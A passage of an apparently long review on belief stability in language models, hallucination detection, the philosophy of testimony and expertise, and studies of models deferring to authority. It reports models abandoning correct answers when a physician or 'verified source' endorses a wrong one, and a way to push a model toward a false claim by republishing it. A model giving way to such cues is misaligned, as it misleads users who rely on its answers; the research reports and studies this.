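To calculate the score, the researchers first train a probe to identify what the model believes. The probe gives each statement probabilities for true, false and neither, which add up to 1. If "true" has the highest probability, the statement counts as a belief. If "neither" does, the model is suspending judgement. Y can be any statement that the probe doesn't classify as false. The threshold r is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs.

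The researchers next estimate P(X | Y), which can't be read directly from a model. They write sentences of the form "Given Y, X", such as "Given Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway", and apply a second probe trained on such sentences. Training this probe requires a rule for when the whole sentence is true, and they chose one from philosophical logic. If Y is true, or neither true nor false, the sentence has the same truth value as X. If Y is false, the sentence is neither true nor false. The probe's probability for "true" is the estimate of P(X | Y). Testing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 629 beliefs about cities against 1,212 other statements took 762,348 sentences in that domain alone.

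The study covered 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025, all much weaker than today's leading systems. The median of the 12 models' average scores was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical uses and 0.74 for word definitions. Scores may be lower for definitions because word meanings are loose, and for medical uses because the facts are specialised. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

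γ is worth calculating only if it adds information beyond the probability the model assigns to X. To check, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts γ from that probability alone. The curve explained 46% of the variation for cities, 39% for medicine and 47% for definitions, leaving more than half unexplained in every domain. Part of the remainder seems to be systematic, because beliefs that were more stable than the curve predicted in one model tended to be so in others, with a positive correlation in 99.0% of pairs of models. However, the typical correlations were modest, at 0.23 to 0.31, and they may come from how certain statements are worded, since every model received the same statements and the same kind of probe.

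A more demanding test is whether γ predicts what a model does. The researchers paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability scores. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged it three times without giving new evidence, using remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge they recorded the probability the model gave its original answer, and they averaged the size of the three changes. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.85 and back to 0.80, the changes would be 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, and the average change about 0.08.

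The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, but the effect was small. The median difference in movement was 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medicine and 2.2 for definitions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and included zero in 24. In the remaining one, Llama-3.2-3B on cities, it was entirely below zero, meaning that the more stable beliefs moved more. The measure also counts a rise in confidence as movement, so it does not show how often a model gave in.

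The threshold, r, is another weakness. With three options, "true" can have the highest probability at little more than a third, and r ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. For Mistral-7B on medicine, r was 0.357, so a belief counted as surviving even if its probability fell to 0.36 and "false" became more likely than "true". One weakly held belief can set the threshold for a whole domain, so comparing different models' scores is risky.

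The scores also depend on how the researchers read the activations. When they calculated P(X | Y) from sentences of the form "Y and X", most scores moved close to 1 and the differences between domains shrank. Reversing the order to "X and Y" also changed the results. The two methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, and the less stable beliefs still moved more in 26 of the 36 combinations. One alternative probe broadly reproduced the main findings, while another gave weaker and less consistent ones. It is therefore safer to claim that one belief is more stable than another in the same model than to make any claim about the figure of 0.88.

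Another problem with the score is that most of the statements Y it counts have nothing to do with X. Learning that Surat is in India should not change anyone's credence that Oslo is in Norway, so if the estimate drops, the extra words probably disturbed the activations or the probe. Dies and colleagues give every Y equal weight and accept that other weightings would define different kinds of stability. A version that gave relevant statements more weight would be closer to Leitgeb's idea and might also predict behaviour better.

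### Asking the same question several times

Researchers can look for instability without a probe by asking a model the same question repeatedly. The answers can differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a widely used method for detecting "confabulations", its term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random choice of words.

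Different wording alone should not count as disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. The method therefore groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised program decides. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, and the semantic entropy is

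H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes named G12D, a different mutation. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C and four say G12D. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. A high value indicates to the user that the model is unsure, but not which answer is right.

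Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. A classifier trained on the models' activations averaged 0.687 and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. The grouping step in semantic entropy can make mistakes. In one case, it treated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 as disagreeing with answers that dated it to 1 October 1998.

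Long answers need an extra step because they contain many claims. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions afresh. They treated a claim as suspicious if the new answers conflicted with it or with one another.

Newer detectors often use semantic entropy as one signal among many. *BEACON* (2026) combines it with 30 others, including whether answers stay the same when the question is rephrased, and reaches an AUROC of 0.825 in its best run. Semantic entropy alone scored 0.595 on the same benchmark, far below the 2024 average, so a detector's score on one set of questions is a poor guide to its score on another. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) changes the model instead of the detector. It trains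 the model to give more varied answers when uncertain, so that comparing the answers reveals its uncertainty.

### Errors that do not vary

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit and excluded errors that a model has learned from false training data, such as common misconceptions. Ten answers from one model all come from the same source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

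*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's standard answer. On a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors but only 0.46 for its self-consistent ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. The low score follows almost by definition, because the entropy is zero when all the samples agree, and no correct answer can score lower.

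Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors in this study, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may be ones that sampling does not detect. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

How common these errors are depends on which errors one counts. In the pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning*, about 12% of the false answers from one Llama model were identical in all ten samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten samples. Among answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples distinguished right from wrong barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 in two models. The small amount of probability left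 for other words was a better but still weak signal, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

Probes detect self-consistent errors better than sampling does because they do not depend on the answers differing. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a probe scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on science, its score on self-consistent errors fell to 0.73. Part of what a probe learns therefore seems specific to its training questions rather than related to truth in general.

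A second model can help detect errors, because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. This raised detection performance from 0.79 to 0.87. Some of the benefit comes from using a stronger second model, but a smaller model from a different family also improved detection. Using a second model should work less well if both models have learned the same falsehood. Copilot and Gemini both described bixonimania as real, so comparing them would not have exposed the hoax.

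When a model guesses wrongly, the false claims that follow can be harder to detect than the guess itself. For example, a model that has just written that a chemist studied in Vienna may go on to invent a Viennese teacher, which fits the text so far. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with those that directly followed it, in four small Qwen models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A detector that relies on semantic entropy can therefore catch the first false claim but miss most of the later ones.

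### Do language models have beliefs?

All these measures assume that a model has something like a belief to measure, which *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* denies. The paper describes text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on how often words followed one another in the training text. The walk tends to stay in well-travelled regions, so a model will often repeat itself, but the paper argues that "Mode persistence is not belief". If nothing in the process separates true sentences from false ones, ten identical answers show only that one path is very probable, not that the model holds a stable belief.

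Some researchers write as if consistent answers obviously showed that a model has a stable underlying belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, suggests this by taking incompatible answers as a sign that the model lacks one.

Dies and colleagues are more cautious. They describe the probe's probabilities as estimates of how far the activations support a statement, not as direct observations of a model's credence. They use Leitgeb's theory as a standard of comparison and don't claim that models follow it. In any model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements had probabilities that exactly fitted the logical relation between them, though small adjustments would usually have made them fit. On this view, the word "belief" is a convenient label, and the measure is useful if it predicts which answers will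 change.

This reply answers the objection to the word, but it makes the measure's value depend on how well it predicts. Graded stability's predictions are still weak, at one to three percentage points of extra movement. Semantic entropy has a better record of detecting inconsistent errors, but almost no record of detecting consistent ones.

Probes often separate right answers from wrong ones well, even on subjects they were not trained on, which is evidence against the objection that nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. A defender of the objection could reply that the probes detect familiar phrasing, and their lower scores on new subjects give that some support. Testing probes on false claims that are very common in the training text and true claims that are rare in it could narrow the dispute. If the probes detect familiarity rather than truth, they would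 label the common claims true and the rare ones false.

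## When does an author's authority support a claim?

Few patients who take sotorasib could check that the drug targets the protein KRAS G12C. They learn this from a doctor or a leaflet, and the doctor learned it from other people. When someone believes a claim because another person has said or written it, philosophers call this testimony. Nearly everything a person knows about history, science or their own date of birth comes this way. David Hume called such reasoning "necessary to human life", and Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers still regard it as an important source of knowledge. A reader who ignored authority and refused to take anyone's word would know very little.

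Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason not to. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing nothing about the stranger, which is awkward for reductionists. Non-reductionists have to explain why it would be gullible to believe whatever an anonymous blog says, even when the reader has no particular reason to doubt it.

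How much a hearer should trust a claim depends partly on who the speaker is. If a passer-by states an advanced mathematical theorem, a hearer should trust it more if the passer-by is a mathematics professor than if she is nine years old. And when two speakers contradict each other, a general right to believe people doesn't help the hearer decide between them, because they can't both be right.

### How a novice can choose between experts

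Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. His expert has a large body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, which is different from having a reputation for expertise. Much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning a novice cannot tell whether it is true. For example, jurors might hear one engineer blame a bridge collapse on a cracked weld and another blame it on rust. The jurors know no metallurgy, but Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence they could use.

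Jurors can look at how the engineers argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even for a juror who can't judge the objections. Speed and smoothness are much weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can have both. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in court.

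The jurors can also ask what other experts think. The weakness here is that the others may simply be repeating someone.

Degrees and professional licences are a related kind of evidence, because they record that other experts once judged the holder competent. They are only as reliable as the judgement of whoever awarded them. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but much less expertise.

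Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whom Goldman cites, compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show which studies were wrong, and companies may have chosen to sponsor work on their more promising drugs. Sometimes both experts have something to gain. A whole field may also share a bias, such as overstating its results to attract funding, and comparing its members with one another won't reveal it.

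Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. A novice who can't judge an expert's current answers can still judge some of the old ones, because many claims become easy to check later. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with astronomical knowledge can assess it, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after a repair. If a mechanic keeps succeeding when there were hundreds of things to try, luck is a poor explanation. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for the people they train, which restores some of the value of credentials.

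Track records are often missing when people need them. A juror can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past cases, and some claims, such as those about what caused an ancient war, may never become easy to check.

Some philosophers object that using these tests itself requires expertise. This is a serious problem when judging arguments, because a novice may mistake a confident change of subject for an answer. It is much less of a problem when a novice can check the result, such as whether a predicted eclipse happens or a repaired car runs.

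### Walton's critical questions

Often there is only one expert, and the reader has to decide whether to accept what that person reportedly said. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, treated this as a form of reasoning with its own rules. An expert in some subject asserts a claim within that subject, so the claim is plausibly true. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, lists six questions for testing such an argument, which come to this in plain words:

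- How much of an expert is this person?
- Does the claim belong to their field?
- What exactly did they say, and does the claim follow from it?
- Are they honest and careful?
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence do they have?

An appeal to an expert supports its conclusion as long as there are good answers to the questions raised about it. A bad answer is usually an undercutting defeater, which weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If an astronomer says that Pluto is not a planet and turns out to be a habitual liar, his word is weak evidence, but the claim may still be true. Walton also noticed that a critic could defeat any appeal to an expert by asking questions forever. He proposed that the person relying on the expert must answer some questions as soon as they come up, while others count only if the critic has evidence.

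Walton wanted people to ask these questions because most don't. Experts benefit from a halo effect, and a layperson who doubts an expert can easily look presumptuous. A dishonest arguer can exploit this.

A more radical view is that expert opinion is a weak reason to believe a claim. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. But a poor record at judging uncertain matters is weak evidence that an astronomer can't predict an eclipse or that a pharmacist doesn't know the usual dose of a common drug. Mizrahi's evidence is a good reason to ask how often experts are right about a particular kind of question, but not to discount them on every kind.

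### What a sign of authority is worth

The value of an authority cue depends on how often it appears with true claims and how often with false ones. The first figure divided by the second is its likelihood ratio. To use it, a reader starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader has 200 health claims, of which 100 are true and 100 are false. Before the reader examines a claim, the odds that it is true are 1 to 1, a credence of 0.5. A reference to a journal article appears with 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A claim with a reference therefore has odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. Counting confirms this, since 100 claims have a reference and 80 of those are true. A missing reference lowers the credence to 0.2, since only 20 of the 100 claims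 without one are true.

Now suppose that anyone can add a convincing reference to any claim, and that 80% of false claims have references, as 80% of true claims already did. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. There are now 160 claims with references, and half of them are false. A reader who hasn't noticed the change will still give each of these claims a credence of 0.8. If false claims had references even more often than true ones, a reference would count slightly against a claim.

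The starting odds also matter. If only one claim in ten is true, the odds are 1 to 9, and the original cue raises them to 4 to 9, or a credence of about 0.31. A cue strong enough to support an ordinary claim can therefore leave a surprising one more likely false than true.

A cue to authority is informative if it is harder to attach to a false claim than to a true one. Writing two pages in a sound medical style with twenty references used to take training and many hours, and few people with the training spent those hours on fabrications. A language model can write such pages in seconds, whether the claim in them is true or false, so several cues have become less informative at once. Tone and formatting have probably lost the most value, because a reader can't check them against anything. A citation has lost value for readers who only notice that it is there, but it still helps those who look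 it up, because it remains hard to produce a real article that supports a false claim.

The size of the loss depends on where the text appears. A citation's likelihood ratio may still be high in a journal whose editors check references but close to 1 on an anonymous website. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that text is false, and a newspaper that checks an AI-written article may be as reliable as one that checks a reporter's. Readers may be slow to adjust. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, earlier research found that people may take fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it doesn't reflect accuracy.

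### Forms of false authority

An invented source gives a claim no support. The person, institution or publication may not exist, as with the doctor behind bixonimania. This is the crudest form of false authority and the easiest to expose, because a reader can discover that the source is invented without understanding the subject.

A real source that doesn't support the claim is more troublesome. Suppose an article reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in mice, and a website cites it for the claim that the drug prevents strokes in people. The journal is respectable and the link works. Only someone who reads the article and knows that lower blood pressure in mice doesn't show that a drug prevents strokes in people will see the problem. An early version of Walton's list addressed this with a question about whether the expert's statement had been interpreted correctly.

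Expertise can partly carry over from one field to another. *Evidence and Experts*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, warns that an expert in one field is not necessarily an expert in another. A prize-winning physicist has no special knowledge of vaccines, though she may well understand the statistics of a vaccine trial better than most people. Her credentials mislead readers if they give her opinion on vaccines as much weight as her opinion on physics.

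A lone expert against a settled field can have the right degree, the right subject and complete sincerity. The false impression comes from leaving out everyone else. Suppose each expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the experts judge independently. If one says a claim is true and five say it is false, the combined ratio is

4 × (1/4)⁵ = 1/256.

A reader who starts at even odds and hears only the lone expert will put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the claim, when the odds given all six opinions are 256 to 1 against it. Lone experts are sometimes right, but then they often have evidence they can show to others, as Lander and Parkin did with their counterexample to Euler's conjecture, so nobody has to rely on their authority.

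A withdrawn or outdated source may once have deserved its authority. Experts wrote a careful survey in 2020 that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it later became outdated although its text had not changed. Retractions cause a similar problem, because a journal can withdraw an article but cannot control the texts that already cite it. A source's authority therefore depends partly on its date and current status.

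Finally, a claim can sound authoritative without identifying a source. "Experts agree that" and "studies show that" don't name the experts or studies, and a flat statement in a firm tone doesn't mention any. Walton considers the unnamed expert one of the most common faults in everyday appeals to expert opinion. Readers also can't apply his questions to an unnamed expert, because they can't check that person's field or honesty. In the forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) adds that unsourced claims pass for consensus and can then shift what people take the consensus to be.

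### When several sources count as more than one

If two reports are independent, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two reports with a ratio of 4 each raise even odds to 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94, and a third raises them to 64 to 1, or 0.98. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A reader who mistakes five reprints of one press release for independent reports, each with a ratio of 4, would reach odds of 1,024 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

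Goldman shows exactly what a second source has to add. Write H for the claim, and X and Y for the events that the first and second source assert it. The likelihood ratio of both assertions together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The left-hand bracket is the value of the first source alone. The right-hand bracket compares how often the second source agrees with the first when the first is right with how often it agrees when the first is wrong. A devoted follower of a guru agrees every time, so the right-hand bracket is 1 / 1 and the follower adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is.

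A second source can add no evidence even if it doesn't repeat everything the first one says. An editor who reprints 80% of press releases, regardless of whether they are true, adds nothing, because true and false releases are equally likely to be printed (0.8 / 0.8 = 1). Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. If the editor makes a few phone calls first, and as a result prints 90% of the true releases and 45% of the false ones, the ratio is 2. If a release was already four times as likely to be issued when its claim is true as when it is false, its appearance in the paper raises that ratio to 8. So a second source that relies on the first can still add evidence, as long as it would have caught some of the errors.

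Two sources are dependent if one would have gone wrong whenever the other did. Agreement alone doesn't make them dependent. Two people who watched the same car accident will usually agree because they both saw it, but their reports are still independent.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts' opinions are independent unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often learn from the same authorities. Having more experts on one side therefore doesn't settle a dispute by itself. Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on the opinions of a few leaders.

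A reader can check whether reports are independent by tracing each one back to whoever first had the evidence. In TsviBT's example, Carol tells David that Alice is a liar, and Bob tells him that she is a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so David has one source against Alice rather than two.

### How models treat sources that disagree

Retrieval can give a language model two pages that contradict each other. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the stated source affects the answers of 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, when this happens. The tests used fictional people, buildings and organisations, so that the models could not know the answers from training. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked which value was correct. The researchers measured the probability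 of each answer, first without sources and then with a source named for each table. A model counted as preferring a source if the probability of that source's answer rose when the sources were named. The researchers used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables settled the question.

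Repetition reversed these preferences. When the researchers showed the models a government agency's table once and a social media user's table twice, under the same username, every model preferred the user. The probabilities moved by 30 percentage points on average, and by 34 when two different users each had a copy of the table. When a single table named both users as its sources, the probabilities moved by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government.

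This is nearly backwards by Goldman's account. A user who posts the same table twice is still only one source, while a second user who posts it may be an independent one. Yet the models responded strongly to seeing the text again and only weakly to learning that a second person supported it. When a table with no source appeared twice, the models usually chose it even over a table with a source. Someone who wants a model to repeat a false claim could therefore improve their chances by publishing it several times.

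Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as it had given without the repetition, and also told it to consider credibility. In the comparison between a government source and no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training examples contained only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

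These models are much weaker than today's leading systems, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so current chatbots may handle repetition better. A program could also have solved the problem in the experiment by deleting identical tables, but this is harder on the web, where copies are often reworded.

The study can't show whether preferring governments and newspapers makes a model more accurate, because fictional people have no true nationality. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend one ranking for every subject. They cite a classic credibility experiment in which an individual ranked above a newspaper. In 1951 Hovland and Weiss found that Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

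### Can a model's own output count as expert testimony?

A chatbot's answer looks like testimony because it is a statement in ordinary language that the user can believe or not. Freiman and Miller compare two airport loudspeaker announcements with the same wording, one made by an employee and the other by a computer. Passengers learn the same thing from both in the same way, so if one is an assertion, it is hard to see why the other isn't. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) quotes Freiman and Miller on this but disagrees with them. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) bases its argument on how people already treat AI output. They trust it more on some subjects than on others and adjust their trust to its track record, as they do with human informants.

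Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless a human being takes responsibility for it, because nobody can hold the machine responsible. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom an assertion is a commitment that the speaker has to defend and act on. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child has produced the sentence without grasping what it commits anyone to.

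Other critics identify different things that AI testimony lacks. Almotahari argues that a cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, which present models cannot do. TsviBT points out that an author normally stakes some reputation on a claim and can answer questions about how they came to believe it. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model inherits the "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because it learned from people who took responsibility for what they wrote but takes none itself. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker called AI testimony "fake testimony" in a 2023 talk to Oxford's Metaphysics and Epistemology Group.

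These are good reasons to say that a chatbot doesn't testify in the full sense, but weaker reasons to say that its output is not evidence. When a clock that has kept good time for years shows noon, that is an excellent reason to believe it is noon, even though nobody holds the clock responsible. Almotahari allows that models might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the clock's maker or owner vouches for it, but someone who has checked it against the radio every morning can rely on it without that assurance.

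A claim is stronger evidence when its author can be held responsible for it. A doctor who could lose her licence over a false report, for example, has a strong motive to check it. A model faces no such penalty, so its users have one less reason to trust it and must rely more on how often it has been right.

If Goldman's definition of an expert only required true answers to new and difficult questions, leading AI systems would already meet it in parts of mathematics. But a reader doesn't need to treat a model as an authority when a computer can check its proof, as it can for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

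Few answers come with such a proof. For the rest, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) compares choosing between AI systems to choosing between human experts, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence carry over with some changes. A model's arguments are a poor guide, because it can argue fluently for a wrong answer. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems if they learned from much the same text. Test scores take the place of credentials, but the company that publishes them usually has a product to sell. Track record is again the best evidence, though it applies only partly to a new version of a model, and it has to come from the kind of task in question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* notes that models can do very well on one task and fail unexpectedly on a similar one.

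Even a very good track record does not settle how far users should defer to a source over their own judgement. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons for or against a claim. Critics reply that this would justify believing a normally reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sides with the critics and treats AI output as one reason to weigh alongside others.

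The likelihood-ratio account supports the same conclusion and explains why Zagzebski's view can seem right. If a novice's own hunches have a likelihood ratio close to 1, multiplying by it changes almost nothing, and the novice might as well adopt the expert's answer. But users often know something that the model doesn't. Someone who remembers a severe reaction to penicillin should take that into account when a chatbot recommends amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, however good the chatbot's record is.

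## How far do credentials and confident wording move a model's answers?

Researchers usually test how much a credential or a confident tone affects a language model's answers by asking it a question twice, the second time with an added line in which somebody endorses an answer. The endorsement has reversed a correct answer if the model was right the first time and gives the endorsed wrong answer the second time.

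### The rank of the endorser

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested eleven open models on four sets of exam questions, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. Each question had nine versions. One had no endorsement, and in the other eight a person of one of four ranks endorsed either the correct answer or a wrong one. The endorser gave no reasons, and the wording stayed the same apart from the rank.

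The pattern is clearest in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model R1. Its accuracy on one set of medical questions was 0.543 without an endorsement. The table shows how that changed when an endorsement was added.

| Endorser | Endorses the correct answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −0.127 | −0.019 |
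| Third-year medical student | −0.049 | −0.033 |
| Chief resident | +0.116 | −0.093 |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 |

The model's accuracy was 0.924 when a physician endorsed the right answer and 0.187 when a physician endorsed a wrong one. Students' endorsements lowered its accuracy even when they were correct, so part of the effect may come from the extra line itself rather than the endorser's rank.

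The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident. The entropy of its probabilities for the options fell by an average of 0.261 across all the questions, whereas entropy rose slightly when someone of lower rank endorsed a wrong answer. The model got about 81% of the questions wrong when the physician endorsed a wrong answer, so much of the added confidence was probably in wrong answers.

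Other models fit the pattern less well. On the same questions, a first-year student's wrong endorsements raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 0.181, and only the physician's lowered it. Phi-4 did better on algebra with a wrong endorsement, whatever the endorser's rank. A wrong endorsement from any rank changed LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on the medical questions by less than 0.05, though a physician's correct endorsement raised it by 0.626.

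A wrong hint can't give a model knowledge of medicine or algebra, so these gains suggest that the scores without an endorsement were too low. Several were close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, including 0.257 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.272 for Phi-4 on the medical questions above. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the models write anything first. This puts reasoning models at a disadvantage and weakens the paper's conclusion that reasoning gives little protection. The evidence for an effect of rank is stronger. Even in Qwen-2.5-14B, the gain from a wrong endorsement shrank at each higher rank and became a loss when the endorsement came from the physician.

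Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that wrong hints misled three small models more when the hints were attributed to someone with more authority. On medical questions the models had answered correctly, a wrong hint attributed to a physician reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%, while the same hint attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect. They argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations. A probe that could previously identify the correct option letter was right only about 5% of the time in the late layers, far below chance.

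One of the paper's examples points to a different explanation. Gemma-2-9B correctly inferred that an untreated diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high. The model still had the medical knowledge but failed to use it when choosing a letter. Because the probe was trained only to identify letters, its results could not distinguish between the two explanations.

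### Verified sources and expert users

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked five open models and three commercial ones free-response trivia questions. A one-line note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" reversed between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models. The rate was 87.5% for Grok-4.20 and 44.7% for GPT-5.4.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only 0.6% of its correct answers, so this kind of deference is not inevitable. The scoring program could not find an answer in about 23% of Gemini's responses, more than for any other model, but these failures are too few to explain the large difference between Gemini and the other models. Nobody outside Google can inspect the model's activations to find out why it reversed so few answers.

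Both the note's presence and its wording affected the models' answers. Every version named the same wrong answer, but all five open models reversed the fewest answers after the hedged suggestion and the most after the "verified source" version.

Most models deferred less to a user who claimed to be an expert than to the source's note. The note increased GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers by 79.3 percentage points compared with no note, while the user's claim increased it by 20.8 points. For Grok-4.20, the increases were 79.6 and 0.8 points. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

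To see whether the two kinds of deference are separate inside a model, Kumar and Chopra compared its average activations with and without each kind of endorsement. The difference gives a direction, v, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction from an activation h leaves

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the part of h along v gives h′ = (0, 4). If one mechanism produced both kinds of deference, removing either direction should reduce both about equally. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model gave the endorsed wrong answer.

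| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the answer | User endorses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

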